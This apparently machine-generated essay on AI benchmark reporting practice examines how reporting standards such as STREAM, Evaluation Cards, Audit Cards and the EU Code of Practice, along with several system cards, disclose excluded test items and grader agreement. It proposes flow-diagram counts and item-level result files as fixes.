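| Common items | 77.5% | 76.0% | A by 1.5 |
| Worst case for A | 74.4% | 75.4% | B by 1.0 |
| Common items, alternative grader | 75.6% | 76.4% | B by 0.8 |

If exactly one model was right on 61 of the common questions, the paired 95% interval for A's lead across all the common questions is −1.7 to 4.7 points. Chance alone could therefore explain the lead, even before accounting for the missing answers.

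The worst case is extreme. If we assume instead that B would have solved its ten missing questions at its usual rate, A would fall behind only if it would have solved two or fewer of its 20 missing questions. That is unlikely if a server fault removed A's answers at random, but plausible if A ran out of time on the hardest questions.

The alternative grader's result is more worrying because it doesn't depend on any assumption about missing answers. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should check the answers on which the two graders disagree, and a sample of those on which they agree, since both graders may make the same mistakes. If these checks don't show which grader is right, the evaluator should report that the models are too close to rank.

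## What reporting standards ask for and what developers disclose

Readers can check how exclusions and grading affect a comparison only if the evaluator reports how many items are missing, why they are missing, and how often the graders agreed. Several groups have written voluntary standards for what evaluators should report, but some cover grading much better than exclusions.

### What STREAM requires

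STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria, which they revised after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A system card earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point if it also gives further details. These criteria deal with exclusions and grading:

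| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many the model was tested on | If this was only part of the test, the original number and how the evaluator chose the subset |
| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it and how | Any quality checks, and what happened to ambiguous questions |
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | How many there were, how the evaluator recruited them and any training |
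| Human grading process | Instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between human graders | Whether it was high | A statistic such as kappa or alpha, or a reason for not giving one |
| Model grader | Which model, its instructions, and whether anyone checked it against people or another model | Any modifications, a sample prompt and the level of agreement |
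| Refusals | Which safeguards were active, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard testers tried, and how far refusals affected the test |

STREAM's summary checklist has no separate line for excluded items. The full text mentions exclusions under three criteria, on subsets, ambiguous questions and refusals, but reporting them counts only towards full credit, not the minimum. If STREAM applied to coding tests, OpenAI could meet the minimum for o3's SWE-bench Verified score by writing "477 tasks" without mentioning the 23 it left out. None of the criteria in the table mentions crashed runs or answers that look memorised, although a strict reader could treat both as part of how the evaluator chose the subset.

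STREAM's minimum for grader agreement is also weak, because graders with high percent agreement can still have a low kappa. Even a report that earns full credit may not give a useful figure, because the Spearman correlation, one of the statistics STREAM suggests, ignores differences in strictness between graders.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criteria with text from imaginary system cards. In one example, two experts check the questions independently and the evaluator throws out the five they disagree on. In another, three graders mark each answer. They disagree on 23% of questions, discuss each of these for 15 minutes and drop the 7% they still can't settle.

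Both examples leave out something a reader would want. The first doesn't give the number of questions before the exclusion, so readers can't tell whether the five excluded questions were a tenth of the test or a hundredth. In the second, dropping the unsettled cases makes the graders look more consistent. They initially disagreed on 23 of the 100 questions, but on only 16 of the 93 (17%) that remained after the exclusion. Evaluators should therefore state whether they calculated agreement before or after such exclusions.

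STREAM gives credit only for information in the system card itself, so a reference to an earlier card, like the one Anthropic used for its memorisation screen, wouldn't count. It also rates only the reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the card describes it completely. This makes sense for a reporting standard, because a complete description lets readers find the flaws, but a high STREAM score is not evidence that a model is safe.

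### How three system cards compared with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers published these cards before STREAM existed, and they were among the most detailed at the time. Reed and colleagues assessed each chemical or biological benchmark separately:

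| System card | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Highest result for any benchmark | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest result for any benchmark | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one benchmark in the three cards, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Developers could therefore improve their cards considerably just by adopting one another's reporting practices. No benchmark met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving a sample question and describing in full how testers prompted the model.

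The denominators differ because some criteria don't apply to every benchmark. The criteria about graders, for example, don't apply to a multiple-choice test. The totals also combine different subjects, so a card could meet 11 criteria without reporting any figure for grader agreement.

One case study is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had models choose one answer to each question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended having models identify every correct answer, and under that rule o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated the format in its card, but someone who read only the scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 on this test.

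The Claude Opus 4 card includes a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons but gives no sample question. Each question is worth about three percentage points, so leaving out two could change the score by as much as six points.

For most benchmarks, two analysts applied the criteria independently and settled disagreements in a meeting of all three authors, by majority vote if necessary. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini card. The companies could comment before publication. The paper doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed, though STREAM calls for evaluators to provide this kind of figure. A difference of one or two criteria between cards may therefore depend on who applied the standard.

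The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) covers more companies in less depth. In July 2025, the institute rated the level of detail on biological and chemical tests as high for Claude Opus 4 and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it listed no such tests for DeepSeek R1. The institute mainly considered how many tests a company reported and whether the results included human comparisons, so Claude Opus 4 could receive a high rating even though its card met at most 11 of 23 STREAM criteria on any benchmark.

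In November, the Future of Life Institute compared newer models from eight companies. It noted that Anthropic had prioritised biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had not run chemical-risk evaluations. Leaving out a whole subject can matter more than dropping a few questions, and it won't appear in a count of excluded items.

Some disclosures take only one sentence. SecureBio, which developed the virology test, reports that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs, with no refusals. Readers therefore know that refusals neither lowered the score nor removed difficult questions. The margin of error needs more explanation, but it probably reflects only variation between runs, because a test would need roughly 28,000 questions to bring the uncertainty due to question selection down to 0.3 points.

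### Exclusions and agreement in other standards

Other reporting standards apply to evaluations on any subject. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines a checklist, based on 52 papers about evaluation practice, with a public database of results. The checklist has fields for the evaluator's rules for including or excluding items, how they classified refusals and unreadable answers, and how far graders agreed. Evaluators can leave fields blank, and the database shows readers what is missing without giving a pass or fail.

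*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form with 27 questions. The framework covers the data's source, size and splits, but not which items the benchmark's makers excluded. It lists agreement between human graders as a measure of reliability, and recommends that evaluators who use model graders document agreement too.

The sample factsheet for MT-Bench gives 80% agreement between its model grader and people. It doesn't give the number of comparisons or correct the figure for chance agreement. If chance agreement were 50%, the kappa would be about 0.6.

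*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who carried it out, who paid them and what access they had. Its checklist covers which parts of a system the evaluation left out, but not which test items it left out or how well graders agreed. It refers evaluators to other guidance for the details of particular methods.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more official weight. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks. The report must describe how they ran and scored the relevant evaluations and include at least five random inputs and outputs from each. The code does not separately list excluded items or grader agreement among the required contents.

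| Standard | Must evaluators report exclusions? | Must they report grader agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Partly, for full credit | Yes, with a statistic or an explanation for full credit |
| Evaluation Cards | Requested, but optional | Requested where applicable, but optional |
| Eval Factsheets | No | Recommended for model graders, and listed as a reliability measure for human ones |
| Audit Cards | Only parts of the system, not items | No |
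| EU Code of Practice | No separate requirement | No separate requirement |

Random samples are useful because the company can't choose flattering ones, but five are too few to estimate a grader's error rate. If the grader misgraded 10% of answers, five random answers would include no grading errors 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Staufer and colleagues expected companies to follow it because it would help them show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The researchers also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and companies' own safety policies, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report evaluations. NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations covers reporting but is also voluntary.

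### What surveys of published results find

Ghosh and colleagues built a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

The most common gap was the token limit, which was missing for 95.6%. Without it, readers can't tell whether a model failed a question or ran out of space to answer it. When developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained an average of 16.6% of them.

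These figures probably overstate how much information is unpublished. The database collects results from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributors, so a setting that a developer gives only in a system card might count as missing. The figures for benchmark documentation have the same problem. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the requested information, or about three of 28 fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database, so the median benchmark was probably one whose documentation nobody had imported.

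Independent results are rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Ghosh and colleagues found that scores from different parties were more than 5% apart for 7.2% of pairs with more than one reporter, but for 51.9% of the 181 groups of results in which different organisations had used the same metric. Because these percentages have different denominators, disagreement can look unusual or normal depending on which one is quoted.

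Some of these disagreements are large. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, QwQ-32B scored 76.4 in Artificial Analysis's results, 70.4 on the benchmark's own leaderboard and 12.0 on another leaderboard. The database doesn't show the cause, but the lowest score is much more likely to reflect the setup or scoring than the model's knowledge. Publishing the number of unreadable or unfinished answers would help readers identify the cause.

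Staufer and colleagues rated 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each type of information 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was covered minimally and 2 if it was covered fully. The average was 1.30 for limitations and 1.15 for methods, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources. Four Google documents had overall averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, so reports from the same company can differ widely in how much they disclose.

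Research papers also seldom report statistics, with only about 16% of those in Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Grader agreement is relevant only to benchmarks that use human ratings or a model grader, which are a minority of those reviewed. A survey of how often papers report agreement should count only papers on such benchmarks, or it will understate the rate.

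### A flow diagram for evaluations

CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials that McCaslin and colleagues cite as a precedent, includes a flow diagram of participants. It shows how many people the researchers considered, how many they excluded and why, how many they assigned to each treatment, how many dropped out and how many they analysed. Readers can immediately see if 30 people left one group and five left the other. Such a difference matters because patients may leave when a treatment isn't working, which makes the results from those who remain look too good.

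An evaluator could do the same for test items. Here is an invented example with two models:

| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items listed | 500 | 500 |
| Removed by a rule set in advance | 20 | 20 |
| Not run because of software faults | 10 | 4 |
| Refused or blocked | 30 | 6 |
| Graded | 440 | 470 |
| Graded twice, chosen at random | 100 | 100 |
| Same verdict from both graders | 94 | 88 |
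| Counted in the score | 440 | 470 |
| Correct | 352 | 357 |
| Published score | 80.0% | 76.0% |

A's published score is four points higher than B's, but A refused five times as many questions. A reader who has the counts can add the refusals back as failures, which gives A 74.9% and B 75.0%. Counting the software faults as failures too gives A 73.3% and B 74.4%.

The rows on double grading also show that the graders disagreed on 12% of B's sampled answers and 6% of A's. If the sample is typical, they would disagree on about 56 of B's 470 answers, so a different grader could change B's score by much more than the published gap.

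The numbers in a table like this add up only if each excluded item is counted once. If a question is ambiguous and the model would also have refused it, the evaluator should count it at the first stage where it is excluded. For tests with repeated trials and for red-team evaluations, the evaluator needs to count attempts as well as items. Each exclusion also needs a reason, because "20 removed" could mean 20 questions with wrong answer keys or 20 questions that the developer's model failed.

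Even a complete table doesn't show whether the models are missing the same questions. After the 20 removals, A is missing 40 questions and B is missing 10. They could share anywhere from 430 to 440 questions, and the table doesn't give their scores on those shared questions.

Systematic reviews have a similar limitation. PRISMA, the usual reporting guideline for such reviews, recommends a flow diagram of the papers found and excluded. Ghosh and colleagues followed it for their review, which began with 748 candidate papers and kept 52. They give totals for each reason for exclusion but don't list the excluded papers, so readers can't check whether a particular exclusion was right.

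### Publishing results item by item

An evaluator can fill this gap by publishing a file with one row for each item and model. It might look like this:

| Item | Model | What happened | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | In score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0137 | A | Answered | Correct | Correct | Yes |
| 0138 | A | Refused | – | – | No |
| 0139 | A | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Yes |
| 0140 | A | Removed as ambiguous | – | – | No |

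With such a file, readers can compare two models on the questions both answered, calculate a paired confidence interval, choose their own agreement coefficient and redo the sensitivity analysis under other rules. They can also rescore old results when somebody finds a faulty question.

In their checklist, Ghosh and colleagues ask evaluators to publish result files where possible, or to explain how others can get access. Their database uses a common format with fields for question identifiers and a file of individual results. Both fields are optional, as is the number of questions, so an entry can give a score without its denominator.

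The main objection to publishing results for each question is that the questions can end up in training data. Evaluators can avoid this by giving each question a random identifier and keeping its text private. On a multiple-choice test, they should also leave out the model's answers, because a chosen letter marked "correct" reveals the answer. Outsiders can use the identifiers to check the arithmetic and see which questions are missing, but not to judge whether a question was really ambiguous. Publishing a few sample questions would help, and Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

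Some tests contain dangerous information. STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the system card. Developers can also black out the name of a pathogen or the steps of a procedure in a sample question.

This is a reasonable solution for questions and answers, but it doesn't justify withholding the counts. Knowing that an evaluator removed 12 ambiguous questions wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Results for individual items need more care in a red-team evaluation, because a list of successful attacks by topic could show attackers where to start. A red-team evaluator could publish totals and let the third party check the individual attempts.

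The value of private review also depends on the reviewers. Staufer and colleagues' checklist asks how a company chose its evaluators, how it paid them and whether a contract limited what they could publish. Reports scored lower on this than on anything else in the survey, averaging 0.15 out of 2. A statement that an outside expert approved the exclusions gives readers little assurance if they don't know whether the developer could have stopped that expert from objecting.

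Companies may also want to protect commercial secrets, which Reed and colleagues suggest is one reason developers don't fully describe how they prompt their models. But the number of refusals, crashes and removed questions reveals very little about those methods. Publishing these counts could embarrass a company whose model refuses many harmless requests, but customers would discover the refusals anyway.

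The amount of extra work depends on what the evaluator has already done. Evaluation software usually records which items ran and which failed, so producing the counts takes little effort. Measuring agreement can take much more if only one person or model has graded each answer. In another of STREAM's sample texts, three experts check a model grader on 192 of 1,920 responses. If each expert graded all 192 at eight minutes per response, this would take about 77 hours. That is a lot of expert time for a small research group, but a modest amount for a company that uses the result to decide whether a model is safe to release.
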